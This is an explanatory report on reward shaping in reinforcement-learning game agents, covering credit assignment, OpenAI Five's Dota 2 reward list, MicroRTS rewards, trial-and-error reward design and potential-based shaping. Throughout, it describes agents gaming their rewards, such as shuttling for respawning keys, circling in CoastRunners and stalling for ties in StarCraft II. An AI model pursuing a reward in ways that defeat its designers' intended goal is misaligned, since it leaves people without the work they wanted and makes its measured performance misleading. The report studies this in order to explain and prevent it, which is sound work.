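# Reward shaping in game-playing agents: why trained behaviour surprises its designers and is hard to debug

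## How a game agent learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives rewards, which are numbers that score what happened, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect higher rewards in later attempts. Researchers have long used video games and board games to develop the method because games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time. The people who train a game agent usually choose the scoring themselves, and they often add points for useful steps towards a win. This practice, called reward shaping, can make a hard game learnable, but it is also a common reason why agents play in ways that their designers did not expect and cannot easily explain.

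### A game with seven squares

A small invented game can introduce the vocabulary. It takes place in a corridor of seven squares, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. The player starts on square 3, a key is on square 1, and a locked door is on square 7. Each move is one step left or right, and a step into an end wall wastes the move. The player picks up the key by stepping onto it, then opens the door and wins by reaching square 7 with the key. The game stops after ten moves, whether or not the player has won.

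The *agent* is the program that plays. The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the player's square, whether the player holds the key, and how many moves remain. In many games the agent receives only part of the state, called its *observation*. An *action* is a single choice, here left or right, and an *episode* is one complete game. The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities of actions, such as "on square 3 without the key, go left with probability 0.5". In the agents this report covers, the policy is a neural network, a long formula whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights.

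The *reward function* gives the agent a number after every move. In the corridor it gives +1 for the move that opens the door and 0 for every other move. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the fastest win takes two steps left and six steps right, so the +1 arrives on the eighth move and the return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A win on the tenth move returns 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and a game that never opens the door returns 0. The discount therefore favours faster wins, even though nobody wrote a rule about speed. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the standard objective described in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). The designer's intentions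 affect that objective only through the reward values and γ.

### How training changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the network's weights in a loop. A widely used one is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

Each pass through the training loop begins with the current policy playing a batch of games while the training program records every observation, action and reward. The weights are random at first, so suppose the corridor agent chooses each move by the equivalent of a coin toss. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, 14 open the door.

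Next the program estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It calculates each action's *advantage*, which is the return that followed the action minus the average return from that state. In practice the program uses a learned estimate of that average. For the coin-tossing beginner, the average return from the starting square is about 0.006. A game won in eight moves has a return of 0.48, so its first step, to the left, gets an advantage of about +0.47. In a lost game, the first step gets an advantage of about −0.006, whichever way it went.

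The program then shifts the weights slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The new policy plays another batch, and the cycle repeats, often for many millions of moves.

PPO adds a limit to the third step. It divides each action's new probability by its old one and gives no credit for improvements that push this ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If "left" had probability 0.50, the update gains nothing by raising it above 0.60 in that round. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the range set at 0.8 to 1.2, and −0.39 without any limit. The second average was worse than random mainly because of a very low score on one task.

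### Credit, and why a beginner may learn nothing

The agent cannot tell from a win which moves led to it. Suppose the corridor agent opens with a pointless step to the right, then turns round, fetches the key and reaches the door on the tenth move. The return is 0.39, far above the average of 0.006, so the update makes the pointless step more probable too. This error averages out only over many games. Thirteen of the 512 coin-toss sequences that begin with a step left win, compared with one of the 512 that begin with a step right. On average, stepping left first has an advantage of about +0.005 and stepping right about −0.005, and this small difference is the only information the untrained agent's games contain about the opening move.

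The *credit assignment problem*, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961, is working out which actions deserve credit for a later result. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a key and a door. Picking up the key achieves nothing unless the agent later opens the door, and many other moves lie in between. Most methods give more credit to actions close to the reward, so the last step onto square 7 gets more credit than the step that fetched the key. Real games can have much longer gaps between action and reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of Pokémon Red, where an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge for beating a gym leader.

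Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. A *sparse reward* is given only for the final outcome. If we lengthen the corridor until the fastest win takes forty moves and set the limit at forty, an untrained agent that picks each move by coin toss wins about once in a trillion games. Every game it actually plays returns 0, so the average return and every advantage are also 0. The rewards then give the update no direction in which to move the weights, and the agent can play all week without improving. The dungeon game NetHack has the same problem. Its goal, which players call Ascension, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Dharna and colleagues note that this happens too seldom to provide a usable signal.

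Designers therefore use a *shaped reward*, which also rewards intermediate events. If the corridor agent receives 0.3 for picking up the key, a beginner has something to learn from in more than half of its games, because 562 of the 1,024 coin-toss games reach the key within ten moves, while only 14 reach the door. An agent that reliably fetches the key is already much closer to opening the door. But training now maximises a stand-in for winning. Added rewards built from potential functions leave the best policy unchanged, but a bonus chosen by feel may not.

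Besides shaping the reward, designers can help an agent learn by making its early games easier to win. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an online strategy game in which two armies search for each other's base on a partly hidden map. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a randomly initialised policy hardly ever found the enemy base. They therefore started the bases 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance over five stages to between 17 and 28. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 60% of 512 test games against a player that moved at random. In a separate comparison, shaping sped up the early part of training. The shaped runs led by 150 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess, after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. The final agent was trained without shaping and still took first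 place in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public ladder. A sparse reward can therefore work if the designers have another way to produce the first wins and enough computing time.

### Self-play

Generals.io requires an opponent, and the agent trained by *self-play*, which means playing against copies or past versions of itself. In the corridor, one could add a second player and a second key, give a reward of +1 to whoever opens the door first and −1 to the other, and let the same network control both players. The opponent then improves as fast as the agent, so the games stay close, and nobody has to program one or collect records of human play. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play.

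They also list its drawbacks, including heavy computation and the risk of settling on a mediocre strategy. The finished agent is harder to understand because its opponents changed throughout training, so a habit may be left over from an opponent that no longer exists. Beating last week's version doesn't prove general progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors beats their previous choice each time but ends up losing to rock.

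### What "black box" means

People often call a trained agent a *black box*, although its developers can inspect the training code, the reward function and every weight. They lack a statement of the reasons for its moves. Suppose the trained corridor agent, on square 3 without the key, goes left with probability 0.97. Anyone can print the weights and repeat the arithmetic to get 0.97 again, but they won't find a line stating that the agent went left because the key is there. The reward function doesn't provide that reason either, because it was used to train the agent and plays no part in choosing moves afterwards.

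A scripted opponent, by contrast, needs only two rules for the corridor, which are to step left without the key and right with it. If it steps right from square 3 without the key, a programmer can look up which rule fired and find the mistake, perhaps a faulty test for holding the key. Commercial games mostly work this way, on a larger scale. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the publisher Electronic Arts, describes the usual forms. A finite state machine switches a character between named states, such as "positioning" and "saving", when set conditions occur. A behaviour tree arranges conditions and tasks in branches. A planner searches for a chain of actions that leads to a stated goal. In Generals.io, the strongest scripted player, Human.exe, tries about thirty plans in a fixed order on each turn and plays the first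 one that applies, so a programmer can name the plan behind every move.

Scripts become harder to work with as they grow. The goalkeeper in EA Sports FC 25 ran on a state machine so large that, according to Sestini and colleagues, developers found it hard to extend and maintain. *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with seventeen people who build game agents. Game developers among them complained that scripts with many numerical settings were tedious to tune and hard to understand. Still, developers can look through a script for a rule to change. The network that replaced the goalkeeper's positioning rules has about 300,000 weights, and the Generals.io agent has 15.35 million. To change what such a network does, developers normally adjust the reward or the training situations and train it again.

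A trained agent can surprise its designers even when they can read how it works. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used rewards to search for short, readable programs instead of network weights. In one of their games, a mouse collects cheese and can press a button to produce more. The search found a program that sends the mouse to the button, has it press until cheese fills the map, and only then has it collect. The researchers had not foreseen this strategy, but they could see how it worked by reading the program. If a neural network had learned the same strategy, they would have been just as surprised but would have had no program to read.

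### Reward hacking, bugs and good ideas

In the corridor with the 0.3 bonus for the key, the designer might have the key reappear on square 1 whenever the player steps off it. An agent that shuttles between squares 1 and 2 would then collect five keys in ten moves, for a return of 0.93. Fetching one key and walking straight to the door would return 0.75, and the best game that opens the door, with two keys collected first, would return 0.88. A training algorithm that works perfectly will therefore tend towards an agent that never opens the door. Something very similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled after reappearing targets instead of finishing the race.

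This is *reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*: getting high reward in a way that defeats the *intended goal*, meaning what the designers wanted rather than what the reward function rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect substitute reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. That definition doesn't specify how poor the performance must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the optimised agent with a reference policy, such as typical human behaviour, and counts it as reward hacking if it gets less true reward than the reference does. By that test the shuttling agent is reward hacking even if the reference policy chooses its moves by coin toss, because that policy opens the door in 14 games out of 1,024 and the shuttling agent never does.

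A program bug is a fault in code that stops it from doing what its author intended. If a mistake let the player open the door without the key, that would be a bug even if no one ever trained an agent on the game. The shuttling example has no such fault, because the key reappears as designed and the game awards the bonus as written. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. An agent may also collect its reward by exploiting a bug in the game, which Dharna and colleagues count as a second kind of reward hacking. A misspecified task usually calls for a new reward, and a bug for a fix to the game.

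Some unforeseen behaviour is good play. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move that players learn to avoid, and onlookers suspected that the operator had made an error. The move, now famous as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so the surprising move served the intended goal. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and reward hacking at opposite ends of one spectrum, and they add that no objective test separates the two. The return can't serve as such a test because it rises in both cases. One designer told Jacob and colleagues about an agent that earned suspiciously high returns by collecting rewards without completing its task. The designer said that graphs of training statistics were useful where the reward exactly matched the desired outcome.

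## Choosing what to reward

Before training starts, the designers decide which game events earn a reward and how large each reward is. They can use the game's own score, reward only the final result, or list events and give each one a weight. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from real-time strategy games, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, acting simultaneously rather than in turns. These games can run for thousands of steps before anyone wins.

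### Using the game's score

Using a game's running score as the reward takes no extra work from the designers, and the score changes often enough for an agent to learn from it. It suits any game where the only aim is to collect points. In a strategy game, however, the score only summarises how a player is doing, and an agent can raise it without getting closer to winning.

StarCraft II's victory screen shows a score that adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. The score rises when workers mine minerals and falls when the enemy destroys something, but spending minerals on a soldier leaves it unchanged. The paper *StarCraft II* (2017) trained some agents on changes in this score and others on the result alone, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The agents played against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and any game still running after 30 minutes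 counted as a tie.

No agent learned to win even one game. Most of the score-trained agents kept their first few workers mining and built nothing else. More workers would have mined faster, so these agents were not very good even at raising the score. The most successful agent trained on results played a faction that can lift its buildings into the air, and it avoided constant defeat by moving them out of range, so the opponent struggled to finish the game before time ran out. This increased the agent's reward because a tie is worth more than a loss.

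*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes stronger agents that won games, but their score and their win rate did not always rise together. An agent could miss the best moment to attack the enemy base while it was improving its score.

### Rewarding only the result

Rewarding only the result of a game leaves designers no weights to get wrong and trains the agent on the same measure they will judge it by. But early wins may be too rare to learn from. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, this reward worked about as well as a handcrafted one against weak opponents but relatively poorly against a strong one. *FightLadder* (2024), which presents a test environment built on fighting games, found that standard algorithms could not learn to play well from wins and losses. MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, gives a reward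 only at the end by default, and *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) notes that designers often still need intermediate rewards to get learning started there.

Even so, the result can be enough as the only reward, as it was for the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues.

### Rewarding a list of events

A list of weighted events helps an untrained agent learn, and it also lets designers reward behaviour that the game's rules ignore. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) gives the example of an agent that should save energy when it moves its units.

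*FightLadder* replaces a reward based only on the result with a weighted sum of the damage an agent deals and the damage it takes, plus a bonus for winning and a penalty for losing. Users can change the weights to make the agent more or less aggressive. The researchers chose this form so that the better of two players always earns more on average. If damage dealt has weight *w* and damage taken has weight −*v*, the two players' damage rewards differ by (*w* + *v*) times the difference in damage dealt, so the player who deals more damage gets the larger damage reward for any positive *w* and *v*.

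But training raises an agent's own total, not its lead over the opponent. Suppose *w* is 2 and *v* is 1. An agent that deals 80 points of damage and takes 100 loses the round but scores 2 × 80 − 100 = 60. A cautious agent that deals 20, takes 10 and wins when time runs out scores 2 × 20 − 10 = 30. The losing agent gets the higher total unless the win bonus and the matching loss penalty are each larger than 15. A designer who increases the reward for aggression therefore has to check the bonus again.

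### OpenAI Five's list for Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the game Dota 2 in April 2019, has the best-documented list of this kind. Dota 2 has two teams of five players, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a structure in the enemy base. Heroes grow stronger by gathering gold and experience, for example by killing *creeps*, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, one per hero, and learned by self-play. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which each copy makes about 20,000 decisions.

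Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the rewards. The team wrote the list once, at the start of the project, from its members' familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes later. These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | +5 | Every hero on the team |
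| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining one unit of experience | +0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Going from zero to full health | +2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
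| Landing the blow that kills a creep (a "last hit") | −0.16 | The hero concerned |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

The negative rewards for kills and last hits avoid counting the same gain twice. A kill brings gold and experience, which the list already rewards. The −0.6 for a kill cancels the reward for 100 gold, but the kill still earns a positive total reward. A last hit is still worth about 0.4 after its deduction. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), an earlier version of the list published during the project, gave a last hit +0.16. With the same gold and experience, the last hit would have been worth about 0.7 in total. Because one event often triggers several rewards in such a list, its own line doesn't show its full value.

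The agent receives two-thirds of a tower's reward gradually as the tower loses health and the last third when it falls, so it still gets some credit for damaging a tower without destroying it. The reward for hero health is nonlinear. By the published formula, losing the first half of a hero's health lowers the reward by 0.56 and losing the second half lowers it by 1.44, which makes the agent more careful when a hero is close to death.

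### Adjusting the list for opponents, time and teammates

OpenAI's training program changed the raw numbers in this list in several ways before the agent learned from them. Without those changes, winning looks minor, since a hero who collects 1,000 gold earns 6.0, more than the 5 for the win.

The reward function subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both teams gains 100 gold, each one earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, so the net reward is zero. Without this *zero-sum* correction, two copies of the agent could both have collected high rewards by leaving each other alone. dfarhi points out that the correction also gives defending a tower value, because losing it lowers the defenders' reward by as much as destroying it raises the attackers' reward.

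The program also reduced rewards as the game went on. Heroes become much more powerful over time, so the late game produces more kills and more gold, and training would otherwise concentrate on it. Each reward earned *T* minutes into the game became

reward × 0.6^(T/10)

Destroying a tower worth 2.25 in a quick attack at 20 minutes therefore earns 2.25 × 0.36 = 0.81. The reward for winning was exempt from this reduction. At 40 minutes a barracks is worth only 0.78, while a win is still worth the full 5, so late in a game the result outweighs most other events. dfarhi's 2018 description has no such exemption. In that version, the rewards connected with winning totalled 10 points, which would have shrunk to 1.3 by 40 minutes.

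The last adjustment divided rewards among teammates. OpenAI called it *team spirit* and wrote it as τ, a number between 0 and 1:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × hero's own reward + τ × team's average reward

Suppose one hero earns 1.0 and the other four earn nothing, so the team's average is 0.2. At a team spirit of 0.5, the first hero gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1. At 0, the first hero keeps the full 1.0, and at 1, all five get 0.2.

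Team spirit determines whether a hero gains reward by sacrificing itself. Suppose a hero dies, for a penalty of 1.0, so that a teammate can collect 300 gold, for a reward of 1.8. The team gains 0.8, or 0.16 per hero. Ignoring the enemy's rewards, the hero who dies loses 1.0 at a team spirit of 0, gains 0.16 at a team spirit of 1, and breaks even at about 0.86. OpenAI wanted heroes to act for the team, but it started training with a low value because a beginner learns more easily from the consequences of its own actions. Tests by Berner and colleagues supported this choice: a team spirit of 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, but 0.5 soon overtook it. Over the main training run, OpenAI raised the value from 0.3 to 1.0.

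The discount factor, γ, also changes the balance. Berner and colleagues express it as a *horizon*, the length of one step divided by 1 − γ, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still count. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the 5 points that the reward table gives for a win are worth only about 0.2 when the win is ten minutes away. With the 840 seconds that the team used by the end, the same 5 points are worth about 2.4. A skilled agent won more often when the researchers continued its training with longer horizons.

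### The penalty for the wrong lane

The strangest entry in the list is the penalty of 0.15 per second for being in the wrong lane. Dota 2 has three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases. Before discounting and the other adjustments, a hero who spends 34 seconds in the wrong lane loses more than the 5 points awarded for winning. Someone who saw only the table might predict that the agent would never leave its lane, even to avoid losing the game.

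That prediction would be wrong, because the penalty applied only to part of each training game. Berner and colleagues explain its purpose in their appendix on exploration. At one stage the agents had started to move as a group of five along a single lane and fight whoever they met. This paid well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The team therefore assigned each hero a random subset of lanes in every training game and penalised it for leaving them. OpenAI (2018) adds that the penalty stopped at a randomly chosen time in the game. According to dfarhi, the network could observe its assignment, and in evaluation games every hero was free to use all the lanes. (dfarhi lists the penalty as 0.02. If that applied at each of the agent's 7.5 decisions per second, it is the same 0.15.)

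The finished agent moved its heroes between areas of the map much more often than human players do. Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments and found that the assignments helped little, so the penalty that looks largest in the table may not have been necessary.

### Training on Dota 2 without the list

Berner and colleagues also ran a small-scale experiment without the shaped rewards. They rewarded an agent only for the result and lengthened its horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. The longer horizon was essential because, with a horizon of 180 seconds, at the start of the game a win 45 minutes away would have counted for less than a millionth of its full value.

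The team measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses. Random play is rated 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent trained on results reached 155, far above the 100 of OpenAI's hand-scripted player, but it needed much more experience to get there than an agent with the full list. The researchers noticed that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, which fits with a reward that arrives only when the game is over.

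OpenAI had seen something similar in a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side. There, an agent trained only on wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. Both comparisons suggest that the list mainly saved training time. They don't establish whether an agent without it would eventually have caught up, because the researchers didn't train one at close to full scale.

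Other events from the project suggest that a reward list can contain unnecessary or even faulty entries without anyone noticing. OpenAI had given its one-against-one agent a special reward for *creep blocking*, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. Then a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned the technique without that reward. The code behind the agent that first beat amateur teams contained a bug that heavily penalised reaching level 25, which players want to do.

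The agent could also get better at winning without earning more shaped reward. While looking into another problem, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros. The new version won about 55% of its games against the old one, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training never found this improvement because it barely changed the reward being maximised.

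### When other rewards outweigh the win

In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues trained agents for MicroRTS with a much shorter list of rewards, which they picked by hand and tuned very little. The agent gets 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. It also gets 4 for each combat unit it produces, 1 for each worker, 1 for each resource it harvests, 0.2 for each building it constructs and 1 for each valid attack order. It receives the attack reward when it gives the order, before the attack has finished.

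The researchers acknowledge that an agent can earn more from these other activities than from winning. In an invented example, one agent wins quickly after harvesting 5 resources, producing 2 workers and 2 combat units, putting up one building and ordering 6 attacks. Before discounting, it earns 31.2, including 10 for the win. Another agent plays to a draw with 20 resources, 3 workers, 5 combat units, one building and 15 attacks, and it earns 58.2. Discounting makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so producing a combat unit now is worth more than a win 92 steps away. A much larger reward for winning might help, but the researchers avoided it because they had heard that large rewards can make learning worse.

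When the researchers repeated their training runs with four different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, the shaped return usually came out much the same, but the win and loss results could differ drastically. A designer who watched only the shaped return would have thought these agents were equally good.

Shaped return and game results also diverged between two versions of the agent. One version chose orders for its units one at a time, and the other chose an action for every square of the map at once. The second earned a much higher shaped return by harvesting more and producing more combat units, but its win and loss results were about the same. The shaped reward still produced a strong player. After 63 hours of training on one machine, the best agent won 91% of its evaluation games against earlier bots on the single map it had trained on. Huang and colleagues used wins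 and losses, not the shaped return, to choose which runs to evaluate.

Researchers tend to reuse rewards like these. *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments* (2023) trained a different kind of network on the same game and kept the reward as close as possible to the one from Gym-μRTS. Copying a reward makes results easier to compare, but it relies on a reward that works for one agent also working for another.

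### Tuning by trial and error

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. They first surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined it by trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward someone else had written. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

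They then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of a grid and water is in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

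The designers could have given a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, since every available algorithm could learn from that, but 97% of them added shaping anyway. The submitted rewards made the intended behaviour optimal in 83% of cases when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's faulty reward gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. This ranks the four situations sensibly, but rewards add up over time, and an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even on a lucky trip, where the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty, it earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1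 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards by judging how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate.

The researchers also tested whether a reward that works with one algorithm works with others. They took 107 rewards that participants had tried and that were correct in the easier layouts, and trained agents on each using PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning. PPO and A2C are policy-gradient methods, while DDQN and Q-learning estimate the return of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over 5,000 training games, so it reflected both how fast an agent learned and how well it finally played.

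One reward scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 steps per game, but only 107 with A2C. These were the most extreme results among many, so luck probably exaggerated the gap. The gap was still very large when the researchers repeated the test 30 times, with averages of about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C.

The general pattern was more worrying than the extreme case, because a reward's rank under one algorithm was a poor guide to its rank under another. Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards from best to worst under each algorithm and measured the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs. Changing the discount factor, γ, within one algorithm had a similar effect. Across 5,196 rewards for Q-learning,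 the correlation between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was just 0.07.

A reward tuned by trial and error can end up suited to one algorithm and its settings, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. They judged that 15 of 22 participants had overfit their rewards, because each had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. That evidence is weaker than the rankings, since the researchers didn't rerun the participants' own algorithms and settings. All the experiments used one small grid game, so the exact figures may not carry over to a game like Dota 2.

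The problem also makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. Early in the Dota 2 project, OpenAI considered several algorithms and found that PPO was the first to make progress. If the team used its own reward list for those trials, another algorithm might have looked better with a different list.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to express the real task and one to help a particular algorithm learn. Designers can then change the second freely and judge every agent by the first. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they trained on the shaped reward and picked their best runs by wins and losses.

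## Adding guidance without changing the best strategy

Designers can add a reward that helps an agent learn to the task's own reward without changing the best strategy, as long as the added reward has a particular mathematical form. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*. The theory dates from 1999, and a simulated bicycle that rode in circles helped to prompt it.

### A bicycle and a corridor

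Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it approached the goal and riding away without penalty. The researchers recognised that their reward function favoured this behaviour.

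Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a corridor of four squares and a goal just beyond the fourth. Each step between squares gives a reward of −1, and the step from square 4 into the goal gives 100. Suppose the agent starts on square 1 and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step right between squares. A step right then earns 2 and a step left still earns −1, so stepping right and then left earns 1 in total. The agent can repeat this pair of steps for as long as the game lasts.

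The discount factor γ decides whether this is worth doing. If the agent shuttles between two squares for ever, its return is

2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

If it goes straight to the goal, its return is

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

With γ = 0.99, shuttling returns about 51 and going straight returns about 103, so the best agent finishes the game. With γ = 0.999, shuttling returns about 501 and going straight about 106, so the best agent never finishes. The best strategy switches at a γ of about 0.995.

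Designers can have good reasons to raise γ, as OpenAI did in Dota 2 to give a distant win more weight. In this corridor, raising γ makes the agent abandon the goal, even though the game and the rewards have not changed. A designer who had watched the agent behave well at 0.99 would have had no warning of this.

### Rewarding changes in a potential

According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the bicycle's failure motivated the work of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method starts with a *potential function* Φ, which gives every state of the game a score. For the bicycle, the score could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

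F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

Ignoring the discount, the agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls back. The bicycle would have lost as much reward for each metre ridden away from the goal as it gained for each metre towards it, so riding a full circle would have given it no net reward.

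A designer could also use Φ directly and reward the agent on every step with the score of its current state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this direct reward, which depends on how good the state is, with the potential-based reward, which depends on how much the state improves. With the direct reward, an agent can keep earning reward by staying in a good state. Most participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment set rewards in a similar way, by judging how good each situation was.

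### Why the best strategy stays the same

The proof needs only addition. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short version of it. Take any episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. After discounting, the extra rewards are:

| Move | Extra reward after discounting |
|---|---|
| 1 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 2 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 3 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
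| … | … |
| n | γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) |

The first row contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these two terms cancel. The second and third rows cancel in the same way, and so on down the table. Only two terms survive, one from the last state and one from the first:

total extra reward = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Now suppose the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. The first term disappears. (It also disappears in a game that never ends, if γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, because γⁿ shrinks towards zero.) That leaves

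shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence the game's starting state, so every policy loses the same amount on average. The policy with the highest original return therefore still has the highest shaped return. The differences in average return between policies also stay the same, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

The same sum works from the middle of a game. If the agent is in state s, the return from every available action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change either. The argument holds for any Φ, so the best strategy would stay the same even if a designer chose the values of Φ at random.

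### The corridor with a potential

Klassen gives the four squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With the goal's potential set to zero, the returns from square 1 are:

| Reward | γ | Straight to the goal | Shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 94.1 | −100 |
| Original plus 3 for each step right | 0.99 | 103.0 | 50.8 |
| Original plus potential-based reward | 0.99 | 94.1 | −100 |
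| Original | 0.999 | 96.7 | −1,000 |
| Original plus 3 for each step right | 0.999 | 105.7 | 500.8 |
| Original plus potential-based reward | 0.999 | 96.7 | −1,000 |

The potential-based reward gives the same returns as the original because square 1 has a potential of 0. But the rewards for individual moves are very different. With γ = 0.999, the first step to the right gives 1.997 instead of −1, and stepping back gives −4. An untrained agent therefore gets useful information from its first move, long before it reaches the goal. The last step gives only 91 because the agent loses the potential of 9 it had built up.

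The method also fixes the key-and-door corridor from the start of this report, where a bonus of 0.3 for each key made collecting keys forever the best strategy. The designer can instead set the potential Φ to 0.3 while the player holds a key and to 0 otherwise. Stepping onto a second key doesn't raise the potential, because the player already has one. The shuttling agent now gets a return of 0, and the fastest win gets 0.48, the same as without guidance.

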